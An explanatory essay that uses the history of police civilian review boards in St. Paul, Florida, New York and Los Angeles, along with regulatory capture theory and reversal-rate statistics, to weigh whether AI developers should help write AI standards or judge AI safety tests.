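# Whether AI Developers Should Sit on the Bodies That Evaluate and Standardize AI

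## What it means for a regulated party to have a seat

Several kinds of organisation now write rules for AI or test AI models for dangerous abilities. The companies that build the models hold much of the information these organisations need, such as how engineers trained a model, what it did in internal tests, and which safeguards failed. Those companies are also subject to the rules and affected by the test results. Whether their employees should help write the standards or judge the tests, and in what role, is a question of institutional design that predates AI. Since 1948, American cities have run civilian boards that review complaints against the police, and they have repeatedly had to decide whether police officers should sit on them.

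A regulated party is the organisation or profession whose conduct a body judges or sets rules for, in this case a police department or an AI developer (a company that builds and releases AI models). The parallel is loose in places, since an officer on a complaints board judges a colleague's past act, while an engineer on a standards committee writes requirements for products that may not exist yet. But the exchange is much the same. The regulated party provides inside knowledge and gets some share of control, and there is a long record of this arrangement in policing.

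### What the bodies produce

At a standards body, experts sent by companies, public authorities and researchers negotiate written requirements, such as how a developer must assess risks or keep records. In the European Union, some of these standards have indirect legal force. Once the European Commission cites a standard, a product that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Such standards are called harmonised standards, and one European committee is responsible for writing them for AI. An evaluation consortium is an association of companies, universities and non-profits that builds shared tests. It mainly produces benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and models' scores on them. A safety institute is a government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that tests particular models, sometimes before their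 public release, and studies their risks.

Police oversight comes in three common models. *The Evolution and Growth of Civilian Oversight* (Vitoroulis, McEllhiney and Perez, 2021), written for the US association of oversight practitioners with Justice Department funding, counted about 166 oversight agencies in 140 jurisdictions in late 2019. Investigation-focused agencies employ professional staff who investigate complaints separately from the police. Review-focused bodies, the most common type, are usually volunteer boards that read investigations completed by the department's internal affairs unit. Auditors and monitors study patterns across many complaints, along with policies and training. Newer agencies often combine these functions.

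Models of citizen police review differ enormously in cost. *Citizen Review of Police* (Finn, 2001) reports that in 1997 San Francisco's investigative office had 30 full-time staff and spent about $2.2 million to close 983 cases, while St. Paul, Minnesota, reviewed 71 cases with one part-time employee and a budget of $37,160. Finn attributes the gap to the use of volunteers in place of paid professionals. But the cheaper model also leaves the review board working from a file the police compiled. An AI institute that runs its own tests differs in much the same way from one that reads the developer's test report.

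### Seven things "a seat" can mean

People who argue about seats often have different arrangements in mind. At least seven are worth keeping apart.

| Form of participation | Police example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on findings | two officers on St. Paul's review board until 2016 | a member company's vote on a consortium's scoring rules |
| Naming members | a Florida sheriff who appoints the whole board | a developer's choice of experts to send to a standards committee |
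| Lending or supplying staff | police investigators on loan to an Australian watchdog | company engineers who draft the text of a standard |
| Commenting on drafts | a department's reply to an auditor's draft report | developers' comments on the EU's draft code of practice |
| Controlling access to evidence | internal files that stay shut until a case closes | a developer's choice of which model version an institute may test |
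| Paying the costs | a review board's rooms in police headquarters | a developer's money behind a benchmark that scores its own models |
| Holding the final decision | a chief who may reject the board's recommendation | a developer's decision to release a model after a voluntary outside test |

St. Paul had several of these at once. Two of the seven members of its Police-Civilian Internal Affairs Review Commission were serving police officers. In 2015 auditors recommended that these two members, who belonged to the police union, lose their votes and that the commission move out of police headquarters (Star Tribune, *St. Paul officials release results of audit of police review board*, 2015). The city council voted 5–2 the following year to remove the voting officers (MPR News, *Union upset with St. Paul's move to pull officers from review board*, 2016). It also took the commission's administration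 away from the police (Star Tribune, *St. Paul removes officers from commission that reviews police misconduct claims*, 2016), but the police chief kept the final say on discipline.

The votes were the most visible part of this arrangement, but perhaps not the most powerful. If all seven members attend and a simple majority decides, the two officers can change a result only when the five civilians split three to two and both officers side with the minority. The officers may also sway colleagues in discussion, which would not show in the vote count. A chief who can set aside the recommendation can determine the outcome without voting or persuading any members.

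Florida's law shows how much control a regulated party can have without voting on a single case. According to the Florida House of Representatives' *House of Representatives Staff Final Bill Analysis* (2024), the state's supreme court had already ruled that civilian boards could not subpoena officers for questioning, though boards could still read an internal investigation once it had closed and its file had become public. The 2024 statute then barred local governments from running civilian oversight of misconduct investigations at all. A sheriff or police chief may instead set up a board of three to seven people to review policies and procedures. The sheriff or chief appoints every member, and one must be a retired officer. The police have much less control in New York, where they designate only some members.

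Staff are easier to overlook than members. *Civilian oversight of police* (Prenzler, 2000) tests capture theory on Queensland's Criminal Justice Commission, which relied on investigators lent by the police department it oversaw. Commenting on drafts is usually the most harmless of the seven forms of participation, as long as the body keeps control of the text. Vitoroulis and colleagues argue that neither police nor politicians should censor or modify the final report.

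### Four effects in dispute

Defenders of police seats argue mainly from expertise. Dave Titus, then head of the St. Paul police union, objected to a panel of civilians who had "never ever walked in the shoes of being a cop". He argued more carefully that the board had to decide whether officers departed from policy, procedure and training, and that someone with the training is better placed to see this. Council president Russ Stark replied, in the Star Tribune's *St. Paul considers changes to police civilian review commission*, that police already conduct the initial review of each case and the chief makes the ultimate decision. They can both be right, so the case for a police seat depends on how much an officer's vote adds to a file that police wrote, and whether the officer could instead provide that expertise as a witness or adviser. An AI evaluator may have a stronger claim to need help,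 because nobody is required to give it the equivalent of a finished investigation.

An oversight body needs legitimacy with both the public and the party it regulates, and the two can want opposite things. The Minnesota Daily's *PCIARC review will set precedent* reports that the president of the local NAACP, the civil rights organisation, called the St. Paul board "not totally independent" because two officers sat on it. The board had just voted to exonerate the officers in the violent arrest of Chris Lollie. Vitoroulis and colleagues define independence as the absence of real *or perceived* influence, so by their standard a seat can do harm even if the officers vote exactly as the civilians do. Finn, however, advises cities to include police departments and union leaders as colleagues in planning an oversight system, to reduce conflict later. Cooperation from the regulated party matters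 more where testing is voluntary, because a developer that distrusts the tester can decline to take part.

Critics of giving regulated parties seats fear capture, in which those parties steer an overseer toward their own interests. They also fear weaker findings, which can occur without capture. A member who has done the job may give a colleague the benefit of the doubt out of sympathy alone. Or the member may see, correctly, that the colleague acted as trained, in which case the milder finding is the better one. Expertise and leniency can lead to the same vote, which is a large part of why the argument has lasted so long.

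### What counts as capture

The term "capture" is often used loosely, and *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) tries to define it more strictly. Under its definition, capture exists when rules, as written or as enforced, persistently favour the regulated industry at the public's expense, and when that industry intended and acted to bring this about. The book uses "industry" as shorthand and allows that other regulated actors, including labour unions, can do the same, so the definition readily applies to police unions.

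The test for capture is demanding. Someone who alleges it has to give an account of the public interest that others could disprove, show that policy shifted away from that interest, and then show that the regulated party acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that the party had a motive or benefited is not enough. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission, since it would come to take the "railroad view of things". The letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, though generations of scholars cited it as proof. Even US airline regulation, which they think comes closest to meeting the full standard, falls short on the last step. By the same reasoning, the presence of two union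 members with votes in St. Paul establishes only an opportunity and perhaps a motive.

The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that one might infer it from statutes that legislators have passed and courts have upheld. A police board can use the department's written rules in a similar way. A body still writing the first standards for a technology has much less to measure its work against.

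Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced entirely. A compromised safety test can therefore be worth keeping and repairing. They also distinguish "corrosive" capture, which weakens rules and enforcement, from the kind older theorists worried about, in which firms acquire regulation to keep competitors out. Police boards face only corrosive capture, but AI standards could face either kind, since a large developer might favour a lax requirement or one so expensive that only large developers can meet it.

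Three routes lead to these outcomes. The oldest in the literature is material interest. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, lists the usual channels: an agency depends on regulated firms for its funds, legislators press the agency on a firm's behalf, or officials hope for a better-paid job in the industry. Evaluators who may one day apply for a job at an AI developer are in the same position as those officials.

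Even officials who want nothing for themselves can be swayed by those they depend on for information. The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, whom Kwak quotes, describes an agency that relies on the affected companies for its facts and lacks the means to check them sceptically. A review board that has only the internal affairs file closely fits this description. Too much information can have a similar effect. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) shows how US agencies, which must by law consider every submission, can be overwhelmed by technical comments that only well-funded groups can afford to write or read. The poorer groups drop out and the outcome shifts in favour of those who remain, so even commenting on drafts can be a means of capture.

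Shared culture is the subtlest route. Kwak argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. In one experiment he cites, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, even though they had been assigned to platoons at random. He also describes a 2010 visit by staff of the new US consumer finance bureau to a large bank. When a bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, the person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but in fact worked for the bank's government regulator.

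Wagner and Kwak both describe processes that can occur without anyone planning them. Wagner says the dominant participants need not be trying to manipulate anything, and Kwak grants that what he calls cultural capture is not always capture in the strict sense of Carpenter and Moss, which includes intent. Anyone accusing a police union or a developer of capture needs to meet that strict definition. But the absence of intent should not reassure someone designing a board, because the process is biased either way.

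### Why a low rate of sustained findings proves little

An obvious way to look for the effect of a seat is to count sustained findings, the formal conclusions that alleged misconduct happened and broke the rules. In 2015, with two officers voting, St. Paul's board considered 62 charges and sustained 14, or 23%, according to the Police-Civilian Internal Affairs Review Commission's *2015 Summary*. That figure alone doesn't show whether the rate is low.

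Nobody can tell from the number. Let $m$ be the share of charges in which misconduct really occurred, $d$ the chance that the board sustains a true charge, and $f$ the chance that it sustains a false one. The sustained rate is then

$$s = m d + (1 - m) f.$$

We observe only the rate, and the other three quantities are unknown. For simplicity, assume $f$ is zero. An excellent board that caught 90% of true charges would have a rate of 22.5% if a quarter of the charges were true. A scandalously lax board that caught only 30% of them would have the same rate if three quarters of the charges were true.

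The other outcomes in St. Paul are more informative than the headline rate. The board exonerated officers on 9 charges and found 8 unfounded. On 31 charges, exactly half the total, it returned "not sustained", which in ordinary police usage means the evidence did not settle the matter. Some of those findings may reflect reluctant members, but others may reflect a lack of evidence, which changing who votes would not fix.

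Comparing two boards, or two panels in one city, does not fix the problem with this method, because nobody assigns cases to them at random. One panel may get more serious allegations than the other. A board that the public trusts may attract more complaints, including weak ones, and so show a lower sustained rate than a board that people have given up on. In a later essay, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that finance presents the same difficulty, because regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient explanation.

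Better tests compare judgments of the same case. One compares how officers and civilians on the same panel voted on the same files. Since the conduct under review is identical, a consistent gap must come from the members, though the recorded gap may understate the real one because members who deliberate together influence one another. Another test compares professional investigators' conclusions with board members' later decisions. The share of misconduct findings that members overturn, called the reversal rate, is most useful when it can be broken down by who appointed each member. For AI, the nearest equivalents are having outsiders repeat a developer's reported test on the same version of the model, or comparing an evaluator's draft with the report it published after the developer commented.

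These comparisons show where members and investigators disagreed, but not who was right. A high reversal rate might come from lenient members or from overzealous investigators. Someone with no stake in the answer has to reread the files to find out which.

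## New York: police-designated members on a civilian board

At New York City's Civilian Complaint Review Board, staff investigate each complaint and recommend a finding, and a panel of three board members then votes on it. The police commissioner designates three of the board's 15 members. In 2021 and again in 2025, journalists obtained records of members' votes, which show how often the commissioner's designees and their colleagues rejected findings against officers that investigators had recommended.

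### From police committee to separate agency

The police department set up the first version of the board in 1953. Three deputy commissioners judged complaints, and police employees investigated them. Yates (2024), in *Report to the Court on Police Misconduct and Discipline*, describes the disputes that followed, as part of a study that a federal court requested after finding the department's street stops unconstitutional. In 1966 the police commissioner, at Mayor John Lindsay's urging, created a seven-member board with four civilians. The police unions sued and lost, because the board could only advise the commissioner. They then put the question on the ballot, and that November voters barred anyone outside the department from reviewing complaints.

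Civilians returned in 1986 on a twelve-member board, with the police commissioner appointing half the members. The board was still part of the police department, and in 1991 uniformed officers made up 33 of its 61 investigators. Anger at how police treated protesters in Tompkins Square Park in 1988 helped end this arrangement. In 1993 Mayor David Dinkins and the City Council made the board an independent agency with its own civilian investigators and subpoena power. Police fiercely opposed the change, and an estimated 10,000 off-duty officers had marched on City Hall the year before.

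The mayor chose five of the new board's 13 members, the council chose five and the police commissioner chose three. In 2019 voters approved changes to the city charter that let the council appoint its members directly and left the commissioner's three seats in place. The changes also added two seats, one for an appointee of the public advocate (an elected watchdog) and one for a chair whom the mayor and council choose together.

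Yates calls this division of seats a political compromise, and the charter's wording suggests its terms. Investigations must earn the confidence of both the public and the police. Members may hold no other public job, which rules out serving officers. The commissioner's three designees must have experience in law enforcement, and no other member may have any. So a retired officer can bring knowledge of police work to the board only if the current commissioner picks that officer. New York could separate this expertise from police control by having the council choose the retired officers instead.

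### One complaint from the street to the commissioner

In 2019 Lieutenant Jonathan Rivera shot and killed Allan Feliz during a traffic stop in the Bronx. *The NYPD Has Final Say on Civilian Oversight* (French 2026) follows the case through every stage. The police department held the case for two years, and by then the 18-month limit for most disciplinary charges had passed. The board's lawyers then had to prove that Rivera had broken state law, which is harder than proving he had broken department policy.

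The Feliz case went first to staff investigators. In a full investigation, they collect documents and video, interview the complainant, witnesses and officers, and write a closing report that recommends a finding on each allegation. They "substantiate" an allegation (New York's term for "sustain") if the evidence makes it more likely than not that the act occurred and was misconduct. In this case, they substantiated five charges against four officers.

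A panel of three board members then read the file. Members can question the investigator or send a case back for more work, and two of the three votes decide each allegation. The Feliz panel kept two of the five charges, both against Rivera. Yates reports that each panel receives about 50 cases for a meeting, which gives its part-time members a few weeks to review files that investigators spent many months assembling.

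Less serious cases go from the panel to the department's lawyers, who advise the commissioner. In the most serious cases, the board's lawyers prosecute the officer before a judge who is also a deputy police commissioner. In 2025 that judge found Rivera guilty and recommended that the department fire him. Police Commissioner Jessica Tisch overturned the verdict and kept him on, citing the state attorney general's decision not to bring criminal charges. The law gives the commissioner the final decision on discipline.

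Commissioners' use of that power varies widely. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit on the Timeliness of Civilian Complaint Review Board’s Investigations*, which covers January 2024 to mid-2025, found that Tisch imposed the level of discipline the board recommended in 77.8% of substantiated cases. Edward Caban, an earlier commissioner, did so in 22.9%. The two judged different cases, and a slightly reduced penalty counts as a departure, as does a dismissal. Still, their rates differed by 55 percentage points while the board had the same three police seats.

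The audit also found that the department closed 51.5% of substantiated cases without any review because it judged that they had arrived too close to the 18-month deadline. The board took an average of 476 days to finish a substantiated case. Its short staffing and empty seats caused some of that delay, but French notes that the department controls when investigators get body-camera footage. A regulated party that controls access to evidence can use up an overseer's time even if it doesn't win any votes on the board.

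### A police designee on every panel

The written rules of the Civilian Complaint Review Board (2021) require each panel to have one police designee, one member from the mayor's group and one from the council's, unless that mix would delay the board's work. Reporters usually describe the police designee's presence as a custom rather than a rule. The charter is much less strict than the board's rules and only forbids a panel drawn entirely from one group.

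The rule gives the commissioner's designees a fifth of the seats but a third of the votes on a standard panel. By Yates's count, each police designee voted on an average of 1,469 cases from 2016 to 2018, compared with 761 for each mayoral appointee and 808 for each council designee. Yates accepts the three seats as the voters' choice but objects to this extra weight, which no voter or elected official approved. The largest police union sued when the board added the exception for delays in 2018, arguing that panels without a police designee would prejudice officers, but it lost on that point.

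The board told Yates that it had since adopted another practice that its rules do not mention. A preliminary panel can now dismiss a case with no police designee present, but if a panel member wants to substantiate an allegation, the case must go to a second panel that includes a designee. Yates thinks this makes matters worse, because a misconduct finding may now need two votes while a dismissal needs one.

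### The 2014–2020 reversals

In May 2021 the local news site THE CITY published *NYPD Oversight Board Overturned Hundreds of Its Own Police Misconduct Findings*, based on an internal analysis by the board. Between January 2014 and May 2020, panels overturned investigators' findings of misconduct on 585 allegations. They substantiated 180 of the nearly 39,000 allegations in which investigators had not found misconduct.

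THE CITY gave the first figure as a reversal rate of 11.4%, which is 585 divided by 5,127. Both the article and Yates describe the 5,127 as allegations that the board substantiated, but those could not include the 585 findings that the board threw out. If the description is right, investigators must have made 5,127 − 180 + 585 = 5,532 findings of misconduct, and panels reversed 10.6% of them. If 5,127 is the investigators' total, the published 11.4% is correct. The choice of base makes a bigger difference in a state audit that Yates cites, which put reversals at less than 2% because it divided by all fully investigated allegations, including the great majority in which staff had found no misconduct. The internal analysis gives about 1.7% on that basis.

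Individual members differed far more than these averages suggest. Two retired officers whom the commissioner had designated, Salvatore Carcaterra and Frank Dwyer, voted to reverse 55% and 43% of the misconduct findings they reviewed. The rates for five other members were between 0.6% and 8%, and the rate for Fred Davie, the board's chair at the time, was 4.5%.

The designees are unlikely to have drawn weaker cases than other members. The board rotates its members, and a police designee sat on nearly every panel, so as a group the designees saw the same files as everyone else. This is close to comparing votes on the same cases, although the analysis did not match votes file by file.

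An employee who had written a memo on the pattern sued the board, alleging that it had fired her in retaliation. They settled in 2022, before any court tested the memo's accuracy. Yates declines to judge whether any particular vote was good or bad.

### How one vote changes a panel

A member who votes to reverse half of all findings still needs a second vote each time. Some invented numbers help to show what such a member can and cannot do. Suppose that three members vote independently, and that they vote to reverse a misconduct finding with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. The panel reverses whenever at least two of them do, which happens with probability

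$$P = ab + ac + bc - 2abc.$$

| Members' reversal rates (illustration) | Panel's reversal rate |
|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.8% |
| 50%, 10%, 10% | 10% |
| 50%, 50%, 10% | 30% |

Replacing one ordinary member with a very sceptical one more than triples the panel's rate, even though the sceptic needs another member's agreement to prevail. When $a$ is one half, $P$ becomes $(b + c)/2$, the average of the other two members' rates. A lone doubter on an ordinary panel nearly always loses, but here the sceptic agrees with the doubter half the time. Replacing a second ordinary member with a sceptic triples the rate again.

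Real votes are not independent, because a weak case raises doubts in every member and members discuss cases before they vote. If the two sceptics in the last row always agreed, the panel would reverse 50% of findings rather than 30%. The middle row resembles the board's record from 2014 to 2020, but that doesn't prove that the board worked this way.

### The panels of 2025

On March 31, 2025, a board panel reversed 91 of 190 misconduct findings, or 48%, according to *This Eric Adams Appointee and NY Post Veteran Is Upending Police Oversight*, an article by the New York news site Hell Gate, which had seen the board's internal documents. The police designee on the panel was Joseph Fox, who had spent 37 years in the department. Pat Smith, a former *New York Post* columnist, held one of Mayor Eric Adams's seats, and AU Hogan held one of the council's. Fox and Smith formed the majorities.

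One Brooklyn case, in which dozens of officers had responded to reports of gunfire, accounted for 29 of the 91 reversals. This affects the statistics because one judgment about an incident can decide many allegations at once. Excluding that case, the panel still reversed 62 of at most 161 findings, or at least 38%.

The same three members met again in May and reversed 59 of 146 findings, about 40%. Hell Gate's *Eric Adams Appointee and NY Post Veteran Can't Stop, Won't Stop* reports that Smith, the mayor's appointee, voted to reverse more often than Fox did. Keeping the police off the panel would have removed Fox but not Smith. The charter bars anyone in Smith's seat from having a police background, so police service or loyalty to former colleagues can't explain his votes. He had campaigned openly against complaints he considered malicious, and wanted complaints to be made under oath, with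 a penalty for perjury.

Hell Gate's *How Two Rogue CCRB Members Made a Police Misconduct Complaint Disappear* describes one of the March cases, in which officers stopped, frisked and arrested a 20-year-old, whom it calls Andre, in the Bronx on Halloween 2023. The officers said they had seen a bulge in his pocket and suspected a gun. Investigators found no bulge in the body-camera footage, and a bulge alone does not legally justify a stop. The investigators substantiated nine of eleven allegations. The panel upheld only one of those nine, against an officer who said that turning on his camera had "slipped his mind".

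For the other eight, the panel said it could not determine whether misconduct had occurred. That finding is hard to understand in at least one instance, because the officer had admitted that he failed to hand over a business card that city law required him to give. He explained that he had to run off, which might excuse the failure but leaves little doubt that it occurred.

Smith and Fox declined to explain their votes when reporters questioned them at a public meeting. The interim chair, Mohammad Khalid, said he was confident that every member took the work seriously. Hell Gate confirmed that a June panel had reversed more than a third of the findings it reviewed, but by then the board's leadership had restricted access to panel reports.

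### The police case for a seat

The argument for police members has changed little since the 1960s. In a 1966 ruling that Yates quotes, a judge summarised law enforcement officials' view that reviewers need expertise and familiarity with police problems, and that a board dominated by civilians might make officers hesitate at a critical moment. Today's defenders add that investigators can be wrong, and that fairness to accused officers requires a panel member who knows police work.

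From 2014 to mid-2020, panels overturned more than a tenth of findings against officers but only about one in 200 of those in officers' favour. Part of that gap may be innocent, since a misconduct finding can end a career and members may reasonably check it harder. Many of the 39,000 other allegations also probably left little to dispute. Investigators surely are wrong sometimes, and panels should reverse them when they are. But staff error cannot explain why two police designees found mistakes in about half of the cases when several colleagues found them in fewer than one in ten.

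Hell Gate's *The NYPD's Watchdog Is Tossing Out Lying Cop Cases* reports that members overturned 22% of findings that officers had lied to the board's own investigators, more than twice their usual rate. Mac Muir, a former supervisor at the board, says that investigators bring such charges only on unusually strong evidence. If so, members should overturn fewer of them. Davie suggests that members may hesitate to uphold these charges because the standard penalty for a false statement is dismissal. In that case, the reversals would reflect judgments about the punishment rather than the facts.

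The argument from expertise is somewhat stronger. In 47 of the March 2025 reversals, the panel decided that the conduct was within police guidelines, and a retired officer might well know more about that than a civilian investigator. In another 40 it decided that the evidence was too weak, which takes no police training to judge. Yates grants that there is an argument for police insight in use-of-force cases, but doubts that former officers understand the law on street stops better than other members. He also points out that the commissioner and her staff later review every recommendation, so police knowledge enters the process anyway. He examined 100 letters from 2022 and 2023 explaining why the commissioner had departed from the board's advice. The commissioner rejected the board's view of the facts in 43 of them and its reading of the law or police guidelines in 39.

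The main police union, the Police Benevolent Association (PBA), accuses the board of bias against officers. In September 2025 the board overruled its investigators and found against officers in a 2024 shooting. The union's president complained in PBA's *In unprecedented move, CCRB overrules its own investigators in finding against cops* (2025) that members rubber-stamp staff findings in almost every other case and rejected them here to reach a "predetermined outcome". Panels historically accepted about nine in ten findings of misconduct, which supports his account of the usual pattern. The board had already reversed findings against officers 180 times, so this wasn't a new kind of decision, though it may have been the first in a shooting case.

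The record gives little support to a more practical version of the fairness argument, that police seats make officers more willing to accept the board. In April 2026, decades after the police gained their seats on the independent board, the union sued it twice over public access to disciplinary records. The union had already campaigned against Khalid, the interim chair, who voted for discipline only slightly more often than average. He resigned, saying that the union's spokesperson had "pushed me to the brink".

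French reports that the union has also attacked a former police chief on the board, one of the commissioner's picks, for recommending discipline too often. So a police background does not determine how someone votes, and the high reversal rates of Carcaterra and Dwyer partly reflect them as individuals. The attack also shows that a designee who is strict with former colleagues may suffer for it. In 2016 Commissioner William Bratton asked the board to tell the department, but not the public, how each member had voted. Opponents feared retaliation against members, and the board kept its votes confidential. Confidentiality protects strict designees from the police, but it also keeps the public from learning whether lenient ones are typical.

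In Hell Gate's *CCRB Members Caught Burying Police Misconduct Cases Won’t Defend Their Actions*, Davie says members should follow the staff's findings unless there is compelling evidence against them. Andrew Case, a former official at the board, would go further and skip the panel whenever the investigator and the supervising lawyer agree that misconduct occurred. Either change would curb Smith as well as Fox. But both rely heavily on the staff's judgment, and an outside review of a random sample of reversed cases would help show whether that judgment is sound.

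### The board in late 2026

The division of seats has not changed since 2020, but the membership has. Adams made Smith interim chair in December 2025. The Civilian Complaint Review Board's transcript, *December Public Board Meeting* (2025), lists him in that role, with Fox and Dwyer among the members present. The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, replaced him as interim chair in March 2026. On July 31, Mamdani named a permanent chair, Jennifer Jones Austin, a lawyer who runs an anti-poverty organisation. *NAN's Jennifer Jones Austin long championed social justice* (Lau, 2026) describes a long road to her appointment. Smith's term as a member ran until November, though members stay on until a successor arrives.

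In May only 11 of the 15 seats were filled, and the board had cancelled some panels for lack of members. The council's seat for the Bronx had been empty for nearly three years. Feliz's brother said the police seats "are never empty". Vacancies in the other seats increase the police share of the board without any rule change, since three members make up 20% of a full board but 27% of a board of 11.

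The board's powers remain limited. *Mayor Mamdani taps veteran Black leader to head NYPD watchdog* (Kim and Max, 2026) reports that the board received more than 5,600 complaints in 2025 and fully investigated about 2,000. On his last day in office, Adams vetoed a bill that would have given investigators automatic access to body-camera footage, and the council did not revive it. As a candidate, Mamdani said the board should have the final word on discipline, but he backed away from that position after asking Tisch to stay on as commissioner. CBS News' *NYPD officer faces disciplinary trial in 2016 fatal shooting of Delrawn Small* reports that it was Tisch who ruled, in October 2026, that a disciplinary case over a ten-year-old killing could go ahead.

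Taking the final decision away from the commissioner would require changing both state law and the city charter. Abolishing the three police seats would also take a charter change, which French says would have to go to the voters. The rule that puts a police designee on every panel is much easier to change, because the board wrote it and can repeal it.

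## Los Angeles and Minneapolis: officers and civilians deciding together

In New York, the members the police commissioner picked were often among the quickest to overturn findings against officers. Los Angeles offers the strongest evidence against generalising from that. Since 2019, accused officers there have been able to choose to be judged by either two senior officers and a civilian or three civilians. Most choose the all-civilian panels, which have upheld a smaller share of firings than the mixed panels.

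### A panel that can overrule the chief

The Los Angeles Police Department investigates its own officers, and the chief decides whether they committed misconduct. Serious cases can then go to a Board of Rights, where three hearing examiners consider the evidence, decide whether the officer is guilty on each count and recommend a penalty. The chief must send an officer to the board before firing them. Officers can also use the board to contest a demotion or a suspension of up to 22 days.

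The panel has more power than the word "recommends" suggests, because the chief can reduce the penalty it chooses but can't increase it. The chief therefore can't fire an officer the panel wants to keep. New York's commissioner, by contrast, can reject anything the civilian board proposes.

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Board of Rights Statistical Overview* (2021) describes how the boards' membership changed. From the 1930s, all three examiners were officers of captain's rank or higher. In 1992, after the police beating of Rodney King, voters replaced one of the three with a civilian. In 2017 they approved Charter Amendment C, which let the city offer panels of three civilians, and the council created that option two years later. Unlike New York's panels, the panels of two officers and one civilian had a police majority, so the officers could together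 uphold a firing over the civilian's objection.

The Police Protective League, the union for officers up to the rank of lieutenant, supported the change. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed it, citing years of research in which civilians tended to be more supportive of police. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Lenient all-civilian LAPD discipline panels let bad cops off the hook* (2022) called the amendment "a scam" that the council had put on a low-turnout ballot on the union's behalf. It suggested that many who voted yes thought they were making the police more accountable.

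### What 29 firing cases can prove

The inspector general, who works for the civilian commission that oversees the department, studied all 47 hearings held between June 2019 and the end of 2020. The chief wanted to fire the officer in 29 of them. Mixed panels agreed in 8 of 14 cases (57%) and civilian panels in 4 of 15 (27%).

That looks like a large gap, but it rests on very few cases. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the type of panel made no difference. It takes the totals as given, here 12 firings upheld among 29 cases, 14 of which went to mixed panels. The probability that exactly $k$ of the 12 would fall to the mixed panels by chance is

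$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{14}{k}\binom{15}{12-k}}{\binom{29}{12}}.$$

For $k = 8$ this comes to 0.079. Adding the other splits that are no more likely than this one gives a p-value of about 0.14, well above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If one mixed panel had rejected a firing it upheld, and one civilian panel had upheld a firing it rejected, the p-value would have been 0.46. There were too few cases to tell whether the panels were equally strict.

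The difference between panels is in the same direction in the remaining 18 hearings, in which officers contested a lesser penalty. Across all 47 hearings, mixed panels matched or exceeded the chief's penalty in 12 of 21 and civilian panels did so in 6 of 26, with a p-value of about 0.03. But these totals combine two kinds of case, and they count one officer twice because a panel heard two cases against the officer together. The inspector general's office warned that it might be too early to draw strong conclusions.

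LAPD's *2021 PSB Annual Review* (2022) provides more firing cases, listing every 2021 hearing and its panel type. Civilian panels upheld 8 of 22 firings that year, and mixed panels upheld 1 of 4. The table adds these to the earlier cases and compares them with the years when every panel was mixed.

| Firing cases | Firing upheld | Lighter penalty | Not guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed panels, 2016 to June 2019 | 54 of 97 (56%) | 27 | 15 |
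| Mixed panels, June 2019 to 2021 | 9 of 18 (50%) | 7 | 2 |
| Civilian panels, 2019 to 2021 | 12 of 37 (32%) | 22 | 3 |

One case in the top row failed because the legal deadline had passed.

The extra year weakens the evidence if we compare only the last two rows, because the gap shrinks to 18 percentage points and the p-value rises to about 0.25. Adding the top row strengthens it again. Mixed panels upheld between 47% and 59% of firings in each year from 2016 to 2018, so their 50% after 2019 was in line with earlier years. Comparing the civilian panels with those 97 older cases gives a p-value of about 0.02. But the cases come from different years, and the chief's threshold for seeking a firing may have changed in the meantime. The civilian panels probably were more lenient, though we can't say with much confidence by how much.

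### Guilty, but not fired

As the last column of the table shows, civilian panels fully acquitted officers in 8% of firing cases, slightly less often than mixed panels did in either period. More often, they found misconduct but declined to fire the officer.

The pattern is much the same for individual charges. In the 2019–2020 firing cases, civilian panels found officers guilty on 33 of 53 counts (62%) and mixed panels on 40 of 60 (67%). The penalties differed much more. Four civilian panels replaced a firing with a suspension of three days or less, one of them after finding the officer guilty on every count.

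Still, findings and penalties are hard to separate, because a panel that wants to save someone's job can acquit on the most serious charge and convict on a minor one. Civilian panels heard six of these firing cases in which the department alleged false or misleading statements, and they rejected that allegation in four. In two of the four, the officers were found guilty only on charges about their cameras and were suspended for three days each. The panels may have found the evidence of lying weak, and they may also have known that a guilty finding could get the officers fired.

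One examiner's account supports the second possibility. In the Los Angeles Times' *Members of LAPD disciplinary panels say they’re excluded because of policing views* (2023), Patricia Strong, a pastor who sat on three panels in a year, said that in one deliberation her colleagues seemed more worried about the livelihoods of officers with families than about how keeping a problem officer would affect the community, a sympathy people can feel without a police background.

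### Why the civilian panels may have been easier

The accused officer chooses the panel, which could distort the comparison if officers with weak defences tended to choose one kind. The room for this was limited, because officers chose civilian panels in 82% of eligible cases in the first year and a half. Also, 16 of the 21 mixed panels heard older complaints for which the officer had no choice, so self-selection could have affected only five of them.

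Officers facing dismissal usually have experienced lawyers and every reason to pick the panel most likely to spare them. By 2022, every officer who went to a hearing was choosing an all-civilian panel, according to *How All-Civilian Review Panels Help Officers Evade Punishment*, an account of the inspector general's second review by the local news site Knock LA. This shows that officers had come to believe civilians were more lenient, though they and their lawyers could have been wrong. These choices also make any difference in leniency hard to measure, because almost no mixed panels are left to compare.

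The department and the officer's side also influence which civilians serve. Officials draw nine names at random from the pool of examiners, and the two sides take turns striking names. Richard Tefank, then executive director of the Police Commission, said both sides come to know the examiners' track records. Examiners earn $900 for most hearings, and one who wants to sit again has a reason not to offend either side. AI evaluators whose customers are the developers they test have a similar reason not to offend those developers, but there is no opposing side to strike the lenient evaluators.

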